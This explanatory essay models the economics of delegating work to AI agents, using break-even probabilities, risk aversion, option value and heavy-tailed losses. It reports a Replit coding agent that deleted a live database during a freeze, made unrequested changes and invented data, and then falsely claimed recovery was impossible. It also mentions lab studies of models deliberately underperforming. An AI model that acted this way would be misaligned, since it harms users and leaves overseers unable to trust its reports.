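# The economics of delegating tasks to AI agents when failures are rare but severe

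## What does it mean to delegate a task with a rare but severe downside?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands or making payments, as well as by producing text. Organizations delegate tasks to agents mostly to save skilled people's time. Each attempt by an agent at one task is a *run*. Most runs end either in finished work or in a failure that someone can fix in about an hour. A very small share can destroy records or send money to the wrong place, at a cost thousands of times what a successful run saves. Whether delegation is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on events that most users have never seen, and the economics of delegation is largely an attempt to quantify them.

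### The Replit case

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an application with an agent from the coding platform Replit. He described what he wanted in ordinary English, and the agent wrote and ran the code. According to Tom's Hardware, he complained early on of unrequested changes, overwritten code and invented data, but was still positive on balance at the end of Day 8 of the project. On Day 9 he found that the agent had deleted the live production database during a freeze that was supposed to stop all changes. The deletion removed data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

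When Lemkin then asked about getting the data back, the agent told him that a rollback was impossible and that all versions of the database had been destroyed, according to his posts, which LatestLY reproduced. This was false, and he recovered the data by hand. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes. The agent also produced an apology that attributed the deletion to panic, but such generated text is poor evidence of what went wrong.

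The same project produced good work, small faults and a disaster. A normal run completes its task and yields the saving. By Lemkin's account, he and the agent had rewritten the application's core pages on the day of the deletion and made them much better. An *ordinary failure* does not complete its task but causes little loss beyond the time spent, like the overwritten code that someone had to write again. A *severe failure* causes a loss many times larger than the saving from a normal run. The deletion could have been one, but the recovery kept the lasting damage small. If Lemkin had accepted the agent's claim that the data could not be restored, the data would have stayed lost even though the rollback feature worked. He told Fortune afterwards that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the claim.

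Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced three changes: automatic separation of development databases from production ones, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change the code. These changes keep the agent away from live data or make damage easier to undo, but they don't make the agent less likely to choose a wrong command.

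### What delegation hands over

There is no settled definition of an agent, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA works instead from common features: agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. A language model does the planning, and it becomes an agent mainly through its tools, the connections that let it write to a file, update a database or pay a bill. With a payment tool, for example, an agent can issue a refund that a chatbot could only recommend.

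*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as the transfer of authority to execute a task. In practice, the user gives the agent access to certain systems, authority to do certain things there, and a period to work unobserved. IMDA calls access and authority together the agent's "action-space" and distinguishes them from autonomy, the degree to which the agent decides for itself how to proceed. Autonomy ranges from a person approving every action to the agent working alone, with records that a person may audit later. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) argues that full autonomy entails a loss of control by the principal, the party on whose behalf the agent acts.

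The distinction between an agent's autonomy and its access matters because the same model can be nearly harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. An agent that can only read a database cannot delete it, however much freedom it has in planning its work. Lemkin's freeze restricted the agent's autonomy by instruction, but the agent could evidently still write to the live database. Natural-language instructions also leave room for interpretation. *Babysitting AI Agents* observes that agents act on vague and incomplete requests, which gives them more discretion than older automation had.

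According to a summary by the law blog Inside Privacy, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that greater autonomy makes it harder for people to step in before a failure does harm. A person has a chance to stop a bad command if they read it before it runs, but not if they first see it in the log that evening.

### Probability, severity and what can be undone

In risk analysis, *probability* is the chance of the bad outcome on one attempt. If one letter in 500 goes missing, the probability is 0.2% per letter. *Severity* is the size of the loss if the bad outcome happens. A tap left running may wet a bathroom floor, or it may bring down the neighbour's ceiling. *Expected loss* is the probability of a loss multiplied by its average size. If a cyclist leaves an $800 bicycle unlocked outside a shop and the chance of theft is 1 in 100, her expected loss is $8 per visit, though on any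 one visit she loses either $800 or nothing.

An *irreversible loss* is one that nobody can undo at acceptable cost. Shredding the only print of a photograph causes such a loss, but moving a photo to a computer's trash folder doesn't, because it can be restored with two clicks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) classifies executing a trade, deleting a database and sending an external email as irreversible tasks for an agent, and drafting an email or flagging a database entry as reversible ones. The Replit case complicates this list a little, because deleting a database is reversible, but only if a usable copy exists and somebody knows how to restore it. Reversibility therefore depends on the circumstances of an action as well as the action itself.

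Suppose a firm saves $200 each time an agent does a certain job. The agent does the job 2,000 times a year, and each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing the firm $1 million. The expected loss is $100 per run, half the saving. Yet in about four years out of five the firm will see no severe failure, and its managers could easily come to believe that the expected loss is zero.

### Why the average success rate is a poor guide

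Developers usually rate agents by the share of test tasks they complete. For this firm, the severe failure would lower that share by only one hundredth of a percentage point but wipe out half the value of delegating. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a success rate counts a harmless formatting error and the deletion of files equally, as one failed task. It also doesn't distinguish an agent that always fails on the same known tasks from one that fails at the same rate at random, even though a user could easily avoid giving the first agent those tasks.

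To address this, they measured reliability separately from success. They ran 15 models on two sets of test tasks, one of them a simulated customer-service desk where agents change bookings and issue refunds. They scored safety as the probability of breaking a rule multiplied by the severity of the breach. They kept that score out of their overall average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would look fine in any average. The most common breaches were wrong charges and refunds, and high-severity breaches were rare.

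Even this more careful design has trouble detecting very rare failures. In the customer-service test, each agent attempted 26 usable tasks five times under normal conditions, for a total of 130 runs. A failure that occurs in 1 of every 10,000 runs would have had about a 1.3% chance of appearing. The severity scale is also narrow. It counts the worst breach four times as much as the mildest, although the ratio of their financial costs could be many thousands. Tests of this size can compare agents on common faults, but they cannot show that a disaster is rare enough. Rabanser and colleagues note that aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

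How much the gap matters depends on whether someone reviews the work before it takes effect. In their view, an agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to a person who checks its output but unacceptable working alone.

### Employees, contractors and machines

Firms have always delegated work that could ruin them. In *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, Diomidis Spinellis (2026) argues that people alarmed about agents often treat an ordinary management problem as a moral one, and that what matters is the task, the controls and who stays accountable. He is right that the problem is old, and earlier failures show how the losses happen.

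Barings, a British bank more than 230 years old, collapsed in February 1995 because of one employee. Nick Leeson, who ran its futures business in Singapore, had authority to profit from small price differences between two exchanges, trading that his managers regarded as low-risk. For two and a half years he also took large unauthorised positions. He kept them hidden because he controlled both the trading and the back office that recorded the trades, and the reporting lines were so muddled that nobody clearly had the job of supervising him (Reserve Bank of Australia, *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors*, 1995). The Chancellor of the Exchequer told Parliament that Barings' internal auditors had recommended in 1994 that Leeson give up the back office, but the bank did not act (Hansard, 1995).

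Leeson's losses grew the longer he went unsupervised, and mostly at the very end, so the job itself did not fix how severe the failure would be. His cumulative losses passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994. At that point the group had about £350 million of capital and might have survived if the losses had been discovered. By 27 February 1995 they had reached £827 million, and closing out the positions brought them to £927 million. A quarter of the bank's eventual gross losses came on a single day.

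A contractor brings specialist skill, and its contract and business reputation give it reasons to perform, but the client may lose the ability to judge the work. Spinellis gives the example of Boeing, which outsourced major sections of its 787 airliner. Boeing found problems harder to see and fix at their source, and it finished nearly three years late and billions of dollars over budget. That loss built up slowly enough for managers to see it happening.

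Conventional automation removes the dishonest employee and the distant supplier, but it also removes the pause in which somebody might notice a mistake. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission describes what happened in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). A technician installing new software on eight servers missed one, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. When the market opened, customers' orders triggered this code. It no longer counted the shares it had traded, so it kept sending orders. The system made about 4 million trades from 212 small customer orders. The loss pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

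Knight had warnings and limits, but they did not trigger any action. Before trading began, its systems sent staff 97 automatic emails naming the error, but staff did not generally read such messages. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but the limit did not stop trading. While the system was still trading, staff tried to fix the fault by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old code on those servers too. The SEC concluded that, without adequate controls, the speed of automated trading can turn a manageable error into an extreme event.

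### What is different about an agent

An agent has some of Leeson's discretion and some of the speed of Knight's software. Knight's program could only buy and sell shares, and it failed in one way. An agent with access to a company's systems can choose among thousands of actions, including ones nobody thought of when assigning the task. As Spinellis writes, it can also make thousands of changes before a person would complete one, so by the time a supervisor sees the first error, the rest may already have happened.

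The number of runs also matters, because each run carries the same risk of severe failure and agents are cheap enough that firms use them for jobs that were not worth doing before. If that risk is 1 in 10,000, then 2,000 runs a year lead to one severe failure every five years on average, and 20,000 runs lead to two a year. The expected loss per run is the same, but at the higher volume severe failures become a regular expense.

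Copies of an agent share one underlying model and therefore its blind spots, so an instruction that misleads one copy is likely to mislead others, and losses can arrive in clusters. Ten employees who misread the same instruction would probably misread it in different ways, and one of them might ask about it. Copies don't always behave identically, however. Rabanser and colleagues found that the same agent often succeeds at a task on one attempt and fails at it on the next, so one clean run doesn't guarantee another.

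Finally, unlike an employee or a contractor, an AI agent has no personal stake in the outcome. An employee who causes a disaster may lose their job, and a contractor may be sued and lose the client. Economists call the problem of relying on someone whose interests differ from your own the *principal-agent problem*, and the usual remedies are pay, penalties and the prospect of future work. An AI agent has no wages or savings to lose, so any penalty falls on the people and firms behind it. Tomašev and colleagues think most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda against their users, but they cite laboratory studies in which models deliberately underperformed on tests.

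It is less obvious that a stake always makes a delegate safer, because people with something to lose also have a reason to hide their failures. Leeson hid his losses for years, though the official inquiry could not establish his motives. An AI agent lacks that reason for concealment, but Lemkin still received a false report from one, and managers have less practice in spotting false reports from agents. Spinellis observes that people have learned to recognise evasion and inexperience in one another, but not fluent reasoning built on a false premise. He also doubts that an agent would balk at an instruction that is formally correct but plainly absurd, as a conscientious employee might.

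### The four quantities

Whether to delegate a task depends on the saving on a normal run, the chance of a severe failure, the size of the resulting loss, and the cost of reducing that chance or loss. The firm above saves $200 on a normal run and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $1 million. The saving and the size of the loss determine the *break-even probability*, the chance of severe failure at which delegating is worth as much as not delegating.

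The cost of reducing the risk is the cost of checking and containment. *Checking* is review by a person or another system to make a severe failure less likely. *Containment* is the use of limits, backups and similar measures to reduce the damage when one happens. Knight had neither a second technician to review the installation, which would have been checking, nor an automatic stop tied to the $2 million limit, which would have been containment. Either can cost more than it is worth. Tomašev and colleagues expect that, for high-consequence tasks, a human delegate may be cheaper than an agent once the cost of monitoring the agent is included. A second technician would have cost far less than the $460 million Knight lost, but Knight would have had to pay for that review at every installation, and most of the reviews would presumably have found nothing.

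## When is the saving worth the risk?

### The break-even probability

Write *b* for the saving on a run, *p* for the chance of a severe failure, and *L* for the loss that such a failure causes. Over a long series of runs, each run brings in *b* on average and costs *p* × *L* in severe failures. A firm that cares only about its average result, which economists call *risk-neutral*, should delegate when

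*b* > *p* × *L*

Dividing both sides by *L* gives the break-even probability, *b*/*L*. For the firm that saves $200 a run and could lose $1 million, it is 1 in 5,000. The firm's risk is 1 in 10,000, so delegating is worth $100 a run after expected losses. That gain disappears if either the risk or the loss turns out to be twice as large.

The saving has to be an average too. Suppose a successful run saves $250, but one run in ten is an ordinary failure that wastes $250 of somebody's time. The average saving is then 0.9 × $250 − 0.1 × $250, or $200. (Strictly, a run that ends in a severe failure may save nothing, which moves the break-even from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 5,001.)

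Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, give a fuller version of the rule, in which the expected benefit must exceed the insurance premium, the cost of controls and the remaining risk. They also argue that a firm can't look up a model's risk, because *p* and *L* depend on the customer, the task and the assets the agent can reach.

Both quantities also differ between tasks inside one firm, so the firm can gain by knowing which tasks are dangerous. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) works out the ideal case, in which a user knows the agent's error on every task and delegates only where it falls below a threshold. Suppose the firm's average risk is 1 in 10,000, but four-fifths of the runs carry a risk of 1 in 40,000 and the rest carry 1 in 2,500. After expected losses, the firm gains $175 on each safer run and loses $200 on each riskier one.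 Delegating everything is worth $200,000 a year, but delegating only the 1,600 safer runs is worth $280,000.

### Subtracting the human's own risk

People also delete databases and pay the wrong supplier. If a person doing the same job causes a severe failure with probability *q*, and the loss is the same size, then delegating removes an expected loss of *q* × *L* as well as adding one of *p* × *L*. The firm should delegate when

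*b* > (*p* − *q*) × *L*

and the break-even probability rises to *q* + *b*/*L*. If the firm's staff cause a $1 million loss once in every 20,000 jobs, the break-even moves from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 4,000, and the gain from delegating rises from $100 to $150 a run. The running example sets *q* to zero, which is harsher on the agent than most real comparisons would be.

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) states the same comparison more generally. Each worker, human or AI, has a direct cost and a risk cost, and moving a task to the AI saves money only if the AI's combined cost is lower than the human's. An agent with a lower direct cost can therefore still cost more in total if its risk cost is high enough.

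The larger the loss, the less the saving matters in this comparison. If *L* is $1 million, a $200 saving justifies an extra risk of up to 1 in 5,000. If *L* is $100 million, it justifies only an extra 1 in 500,000, which is close to nothing, so the decision depends almost entirely on whether the agent is at least as safe as the person. A firm can't judge that unless it has counted its own staff's severe failures.

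*Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It compares an agent with a chat assistant and finds that a heavier tail of failure costs favours switching to the agent earlier. The algebra is right, but the result applies to an agent that is more reliable than the alternative and costs more to use, so expensive failures are a reason to pay for it. When an agent saves money but fails more often, larger failure costs count against it.

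### What a year looks like

The chance of at least one severe failure in *n* independent runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 2,000 runs at 1 in 10,000, it is about 18%. The yearly saving before losses is $400,000, and the possible years look like this:

| Severe failures in the year | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | gain of $400,000 |
| One | 16% | loss of $600,000 |
| Two or more | 2% | loss of $1.6 million or more |

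The expected gain is $200,000 a year, but no single year can produce that result. In most years the gain is twice that amount, and in a few there is a severe loss.

There is some evidence against the assumption that an agent's failures are independent. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, tested whether an agent's past errors help to predict its next ones. They labelled errors in 163 recorded sessions of coding agents and analysed 950 runs of a benchmark in which agents work under competing goals and constraints. In both sets, a forecast that used the record of earlier errors beat one that ignored it. A plausible explanation is that a wrong claim stays in the agent's context and misleads its later steps. The errors were mostly small, such as looking for a file in the wrong place, and the labels were provisional, so it is a guess that severe failures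 cluster in the same way.

If severe failures cluster, the expected loss stays the same but falls in fewer, worse years. Suppose they always came in pairs, still averaging one failure every five years. The chance of a bad year would fall from 18% to about 10%, and every bad year would cost at least $2 million. A risk-neutral firm would be indifferent to this, but the first pair would bankrupt a firm with only $1.2 million.

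### Limited capital

Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 Latin paper, translated as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954), explains how a loss can matter more to one party than to another. He assumed that the benefit of a small gain is inversely proportional to a person's wealth, so a ducat means half as much to someone twice as rich. Adding up these small benefits gives a total benefit, or *utility*, that grows with the logarithm of wealth.

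Bernoulli's example was a merchant with goods worth 10,000 rubles on a ship from Amsterdam to St Petersburg. Five ships in a hundred sank on that route, so the expected loss was 500 rubles, but insurance cost 800. Bernoulli calculated that the merchant should still buy the insurance if his other wealth was below about 5,043 rubles, and go uninsured if it was above. He also calculated that anyone selling the insurance at that price should have at least 14,243 rubles. Whether the same risk is worth taking therefore depends on the wealth of the person taking it.

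The same method works for a firm with total worth *W*. It should delegate a run if doing so raises the expected logarithm of its worth:

(1 − *p*) × ln(*W* + *b*) + *p* × ln(*W* + *b* − *L*) > ln *W*

Because *b* is tiny compared with *W*, the break-even probability is very nearly

(*b*/*W*) ÷ ln(*W*/(*W* − *L*))

For a firm worth $1.2 million, *b*/*W* is 1 in 6,000. A severe failure would leave it with $200,000, a sixth of its worth, and ln 6 is about 1.79, so the break-even risk is about 1 in 10,750. The actual risk, 1 in 10,000, is slightly higher, so the firm should refuse the agent. For a firm worth $10 million, *b*/*W* is 1 in 50,000 and ln(10/9) is about 0.105, so the break-even risk is about 1 in 5,300. The actual risk is lower than that, so this firm should accept the agent for the same task and saving.

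The last column gives the certain cost per run that would be as bad for the firm as the 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $1 million.

| Firm's worth | Break-even probability | Cost of the risk per run |
|---|---|---|
| $1.2 million | 1 in 10,750 | $215 |
| $2 million | 1 in 6,930 | $139 |
| $10 million | 1 in 5,270 | $105 |
| Any (risk-neutral) | 1 in 5,000 | $100 |

Risk aversion has a strong effect, but it fades quickly as the firm's worth rises. In this example, the firm switches from refusing to accepting at a worth of about $1.255 million, so risk aversion changes the decision only if one failure would take roughly four-fifths or more of everything the firm has. For the firm worth $10 million, risk aversion adds $5 a run, far less than the uncertainty that comes from estimating *p*.

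In this calculation, a firm decides on each run separately and can stop after a loss. Committing to a full year without being able to stop is worse for the small firm, because the chance of two or more failures is nearly 2%, and two would bankrupt it even with the year's savings.

For a firm worth $1 million or less, one failure could take its worth to zero. The logarithm falls without limit as worth approaches zero, so the formula rules out delegation at any probability of failure above zero. Bernoulli accepted this and wrote that a man who risks his entire fortune "acts like a simpleton", however great the possible gain. But the formula would forbid even a one-in-a-trillion risk, so it is better read as a warning about stakes close to the firm's whole worth than as an exact instruction.

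### When a company should act as if averse to risk

Bernoulli's argument that extra money matters less to the rich was about people, and it doesn't carry over directly to companies. The shareholders of a large listed company usually own many other shares. If one company loses $1 million to a bad agent run, they barely notice, and across their portfolio they do best if managers take every bet with a positive expected value. Risk neutrality is therefore the right starting point for such a company.

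Comparing the saving with the expected loss stops being right when a loss causes further losses inside the firm. Froot, Scharfstein and Stein (1993), in *Risk Management*, explain why this can happen even when a company's owners are diversified. Raising money from outside often costs more than using the firm's own cash, so a company that loses its cash may have to pass up a good investment. Protection against the loss is valuable because it keeps that cash available. The simplest way to account for this is to add the value of the lost investment to *L*. If a $1 million loss would also force the firm to abandon a project worth $300,000, then *L* is $1.3 million and the break-even probability of failure falls to 1 in 6,500.

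An owner-managed firm is closer to Bernoulli's merchant, since the owner's house and pension may depend on it. Diversification also protects shareholders less when many of their companies use agents built on the same model. Xu and colleagues show in their insurance model that the part of the risk from a common cause does not shrink as the number of policies grows.

Doubt about *p* is a reason for caution separate from risk aversion, though people easily confuse the two. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* represents a cautious organisation as one that decides whether to delegate using a pessimistic upper estimate of the agent's error instead of its best estimate. Using the pessimistic estimate is a mistake for a risk-neutral firm making a single decision that it can never revisit. Expected loss is proportional to *p*, so a known risk of 1 in 10,000 and an uncertain one that averages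 1 in 10,000 are equally bad. Doubt matters when the firm might learn more and change its mind.

### The option to wait

Economists developed the theory of when to delay an irreversible decision by studying land development and business investment. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict the development of natural land somewhat if nobody can restore it afterwards. Claude Henry described a similar "irreversibility effect" the same year. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later built a general theory of business investment on the same idea.

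Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the standard illustration. A widget factory costs $800, which the owner can't get back, and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At a 10% interest rate, building today has a net value of $300, which by the usual textbook rule is a reason to build. But waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386. The extra $86 is the value of being able to decide later. An owner who builds today gives up that option, so its value belongs among the costs of building.

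Suppose nobody yet knows how safe the firm's agent is. There is an 80% chance that its risk is 1 in 40,000 and a 20% chance that it is 1 in 2,500, so the average is still 1 in 10,000. These are the same figures as for the two kinds of task, but they now describe uncertainty about the agent as a whole, so the firm cannot avoid the danger by sorting its tasks. The agent is worth $350,000 a year to the firm if it is safe and loses $400,000 a year if it is risky.

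Suppose also that delegation is a commitment. The firm disbands the team that used to do the work and cannot rebuild it within five years. In the first year the true risk is unknown, and by the start of the remaining four it will be public, perhaps because other firms have reported their losses. Ignoring interest, the choices are:

- Commit now. The firm expects $200,000 a year for five years, or $1 million.
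- Wait a year, then delegate only if the agent is safe. The firm earns nothing in the first year and then has an 80% chance of $350,000 a year for four years, worth $1.12 million.

Waiting is better by $120,000, even though delegating now has a large positive expected value. Waiting costs the firm the first year's $200,000 but avoids four years with a risky agent. If the later period lasted only two years, the firm should delegate at once.

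*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows that the wilderness and factory theories have the same mathematical form. A decision-maker who learns before deciding can make the best choice in each case, so their average payoff is at least as high as if they had to decide first. Here the average payoff is $280,000 a year with the information and $200,000 without it, so the information is worth $80,000 a year, or $320,000 over the four years, even to someone who is not risk-averse.

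If the firm could reverse its decision by keeping its old team available at no cost, it could delegate in the first year, collect the expected $200,000, and stop if the news was bad. That would be worth $1.32 million, more than either committing or waiting. More generally, the OECD notes in an explanation of cost-benefit analysis that uncertainty and irreversibility change the usual rule only if there is also a chance to learn.

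In this argument, the irreversible step is the commitment to delegate. Losing a database that no one can restore is also irreversible, but *L* already includes that loss in full, so adding an option value because the data are gone would count the same damage twice. An irreversible loss destroys an option only when it removes later choices, as bankruptcy does. Losing the last employee who knew how to do the job by hand can also remove later choices, even if no failure has occurred.

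Progress in AI can strengthen the case for waiting. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models a firm that can deploy now, run a pilot, or wait while the available AI keeps improving. A firm that deploys now captures only part of the later improvement, because its system is built around today's models and suppliers. Suppose it would capture half, and a firm that waits has an 80% chance of finding deployment profitable next year. Ignoring what the early firm learns from doing the work, an expected improvement then raises the value of waiting more than the value of deploying. Tewari calls this the "AI waiting paradox". The effect is weaker if the firm can switch to a better model cheaply, and it is little reason to wait if the firm loses a large saving every month it delays.

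### When only delegating reveals the risk

All of this assumes that the firm gets the information while it waits, but sometimes it can learn only by using the agent. In a later paper on projects such as nuclear power stations, Pindyck separated uncertainty about outside prices from technical uncertainty, which resolves only as the work proceeds, and found that they affect the decision to invest very differently. If the firm's own database, staff and customers determine the risk, other firms' experience may reveal little about it.

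*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models a planner who chooses how much AI to adopt in each of two periods. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit *b*. With probability *μ*, AI is harmful and each unit also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. In the "learning by doing" version, the chance of discovering the harm in the first period equals the amount of adoption, so the planner can't discover it in that period without adopting some AI.

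If the planner can reverse course, full adoption in the first period yields *b* − *μd*, plus the benefit in the second period if AI proves harmless. Writing *δ* for the weight on the second period, adoption is worthwhile when

*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b* > 0

This can hold even when the first-period result, *b* − *μd*, is negative, so a pessimistic planner may rationally accept an expected loss now to learn more.

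Gans contrasts this with "lab learning", in which evidence accumulates whether or not anyone adopts. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) considers that case and finds that adoption should be gradual when society learns about the risks over time. Gans's comparison shows that the conclusion depends heavily on whether learning requires adoption. "Optimistic" here means that the expected benefit exceeds the expected damage before any learning.

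| How the planner learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By doing | Adopt faster | Optimist slower, pessimist faster |
| In the lab | No change | Optimist slower, pessimist unchanged |

The same reasoning applies to a firm, but a firm looking for a rare failure gets much weaker evidence than in Gans's simplest case, where full adoption settles the question in one period. A year of 2,000 runs would pass without a severe failure 45% of the time with the risky agent and 95% of the time with the safe one. A year without a severe failure therefore lowers the probability that the agent is the risky one only from 20% to about 11%, while a year with at least one raises it to 74%.

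Even this weak evidence is useful. Suppose the firm can go back to its old team, reviews the policy once after the first year, and stops if there has been a severe failure. Delegating now would be worth about $1.12 million over five years, compared with at most $800,000 for waiting a year and learning nothing. If the firm had initially thought the agent was equally likely to be safe or risky, it would expect to lose $25,000 in the first year, but a trial on the same terms would still be worth about $280,000 overall.

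The argument's weakness is that the firm learns the agent is dangerous by losing $1 million. The expected values above include that loss, but they treat the firm as risk-neutral, and a firm worth $1.2 million could afford to lose that much only once. Learning by doing works well for harms that are frequent, small and quickly noticed, but badly for rare catastrophes.

A firm can run a pilot to try to get the information for less. In Tewari's model, a pilot has a fixed cost and builds knowledge that the firm can use later. It is better than waiting exactly when that knowledge is worth more than the pilot costs. If the pilot uses copied data and makes no live payments, the firm can abandon it and lose no more than that cost. Losses are not limited in this way if the pilot gives an agent access to the real accounts. A pilot of 100 runs could also teach the firm a great deal about ordinary failures,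 but it would have only about a 4% chance of exposing a failure that occurs once in 2,500 runs.

A firm loses least when it can learn from another firm's failure. *Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) studies a game in which several players try to discover whether a new technology has a high or a low failure rate, and breakdowns occur at random. When firms can see one another's breakdowns, each has some reason to let the others go first, but if they all wait, nobody learns anything. If firms keep their failures quiet, they repeat one another's mistakes.

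### Heavy-tailed losses

So far we have assumed that every severe failure costs exactly $1 million. Real losses vary, but the risk-neutral rule still works if *L* is the average severe loss. For some patterns of loss, however, that average depends mostly on events too rare for any firm to have seen.

The usual model of such a pattern is the *Pareto distribution*. It has a minimum loss, *m*, and an exponent, *α*, which sets how quickly larger losses become rarer. The chance that a severe loss exceeds some amount *x* is

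(*m*/*x*)^*α*

With an exponent of 2, a loss ten times the minimum or more happens in 1 severe failure out of 100. With an exponent of 1, it happens in 1 out of 10. Multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding up gives an average of

*αm*/(*α* − 1)

when *α* is above 1. At 1 or below, the sum grows without limit and the average is infinite. To see why, group the losses into bands, each ten times larger than the one before. With an exponent of 1, moving up a band makes losses ten times larger and ten times rarer, so every band adds the same amount to the average, and there is always another band. With an exponent above 1 the probabilities fall faster than the losses grow, and the higher bands add less and less.

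In the table, the minimum severe loss is $500,000 and the saving is still $200. In the last column, the firm can lose at most $10 million. The exponents are illustrative.

| Exponent | Average severe loss | Break-even probability | Break-even if losses stop at $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1 million | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 4,900 |
| 1.5 | $1.5 million | 1 in 7,500 | 1 in 6,400 |
| 1.2 | $3 million | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 8,100 |
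| 1.1 | $5.5 million | 1 in 27,500 | 1 in 9,000 |
| 1 | infinite | zero | 1 in 10,000 |

With an exponent of 2, the average severe loss is $1 million, as in the running example. With no upper limit on losses, the firm's actual risk of 1 in 10,000 is acceptable only if the exponent is above about 1.33. The firm can hardly tell from the typical severe loss whether its exponent is above that threshold. The median, the loss that half of severe failures exceed, rises only from about $710,000 at an exponent of 2 to about $890,000 at 1.2, while the average triples.

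Experience won't settle it either. With an exponent of 1.2, losses above $50 million make up 40% of the average, but only 1 severe failure in 250 is that large. A firm with one severe failure every five years would wait more than a thousand years, on average, for a loss that large. Until then, the average loss in its records would be much smaller than the true average.

### The dismal theorem and the firm's own limit

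In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman argued that where existing knowledge can't put narrow bounds on the damage, a planner with limited data doesn't know how widely outcomes are spread, and allowing for that doubt gives extreme outcomes more weight. If welfare also falls without limit as people's consumption approaches zero, the expected loss becomes indefinitely large. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis cannot give an answer where this result, his *dismal theorem*, applies.

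William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that Weitzman was right that the choice of distribution matters, but that the theorem needs special conditions on both the uncertainty and people's aversion to risk, which many uncertain situations don't meet. Weitzman (2011) answered that he cared much more about the simple idea behind his approach than about its technical form. That idea is to compare how fast probabilities fall with how fast damages rise. The Pareto exponent also measures this, and the comparison is useful for judging an agent's possible losses even if none of the values are infinite.

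A company can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is always finite and can be weighed against the saving. The last column of the table shows the effect of this limit. With an exponent of 1, a firm with $10 million in assets loses about $2 million on average per severe failure, and it almost exactly breaks even if the risk of such a failure is 1 in 10,000.

The limit also favors delegation by firms that are less able to pay for a severe failure. With the same exponent, a company with $1 billion in assets faces an average severe loss of about $4.3 million and should refuse to delegate at any risk above roughly 1 in 21,500. A company with $1.2 million faces an average loss of only about $940,000 and, if risk-neutral, should delegate at any risk up to about 1 in 4,700. The poorer company can accept a higher risk, even though its agent is no safer, because customers or creditors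 bear whatever it cannot pay.

Combining that limit with Bernoulli's logarithm leads to the opposite advice. Any Pareto distribution leaves some chance of losing everything, so a firm with logarithmic utility would refuse to delegate at any probability of failure above zero, a small-scale version of the dismal theorem. Neither extreme is a sensible general rule. Shareholders keep their other wealth when a company fails, so the logarithm overstates their loss from ruin. An owner who has put everything into the business has much less left, so refusing is closer to sound advice for that owner.

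## How much do agents save, and how often do they fail as tasks get longer?

### What agents save

The firm's $200 saving per run is an assumption, and real savings have proved hard to measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure them with randomised controlled trials, in which researchers randomly select the tasks developers may do with AI and compare how long tasks take with and without it. The first result was that experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with models from early 2025, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, a summary of METR's findings.

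By February 2026 the result had reversed. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that more recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial no longer measures the effect reliably. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed that work up. The raw data therefore probably understate the saving. Suppose AI cuts the time for half of a developer's work by 50% and the time for the rest by 10%. The true saving is 30%, but if she withholds the tasks that AI speeds up most, the trial finds only 10%.

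Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once. If one developer supervises three agents that each spend an hour on a task, each task still appears to take an hour, though her output has tripled.

AI companies have measured savings in other ways, but the results are just as hard to interpret. A heavily redacted METR study found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI reported that its researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August 2026. But the company's computing power had also grown substantially, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, so agents may account for only part of the increase.

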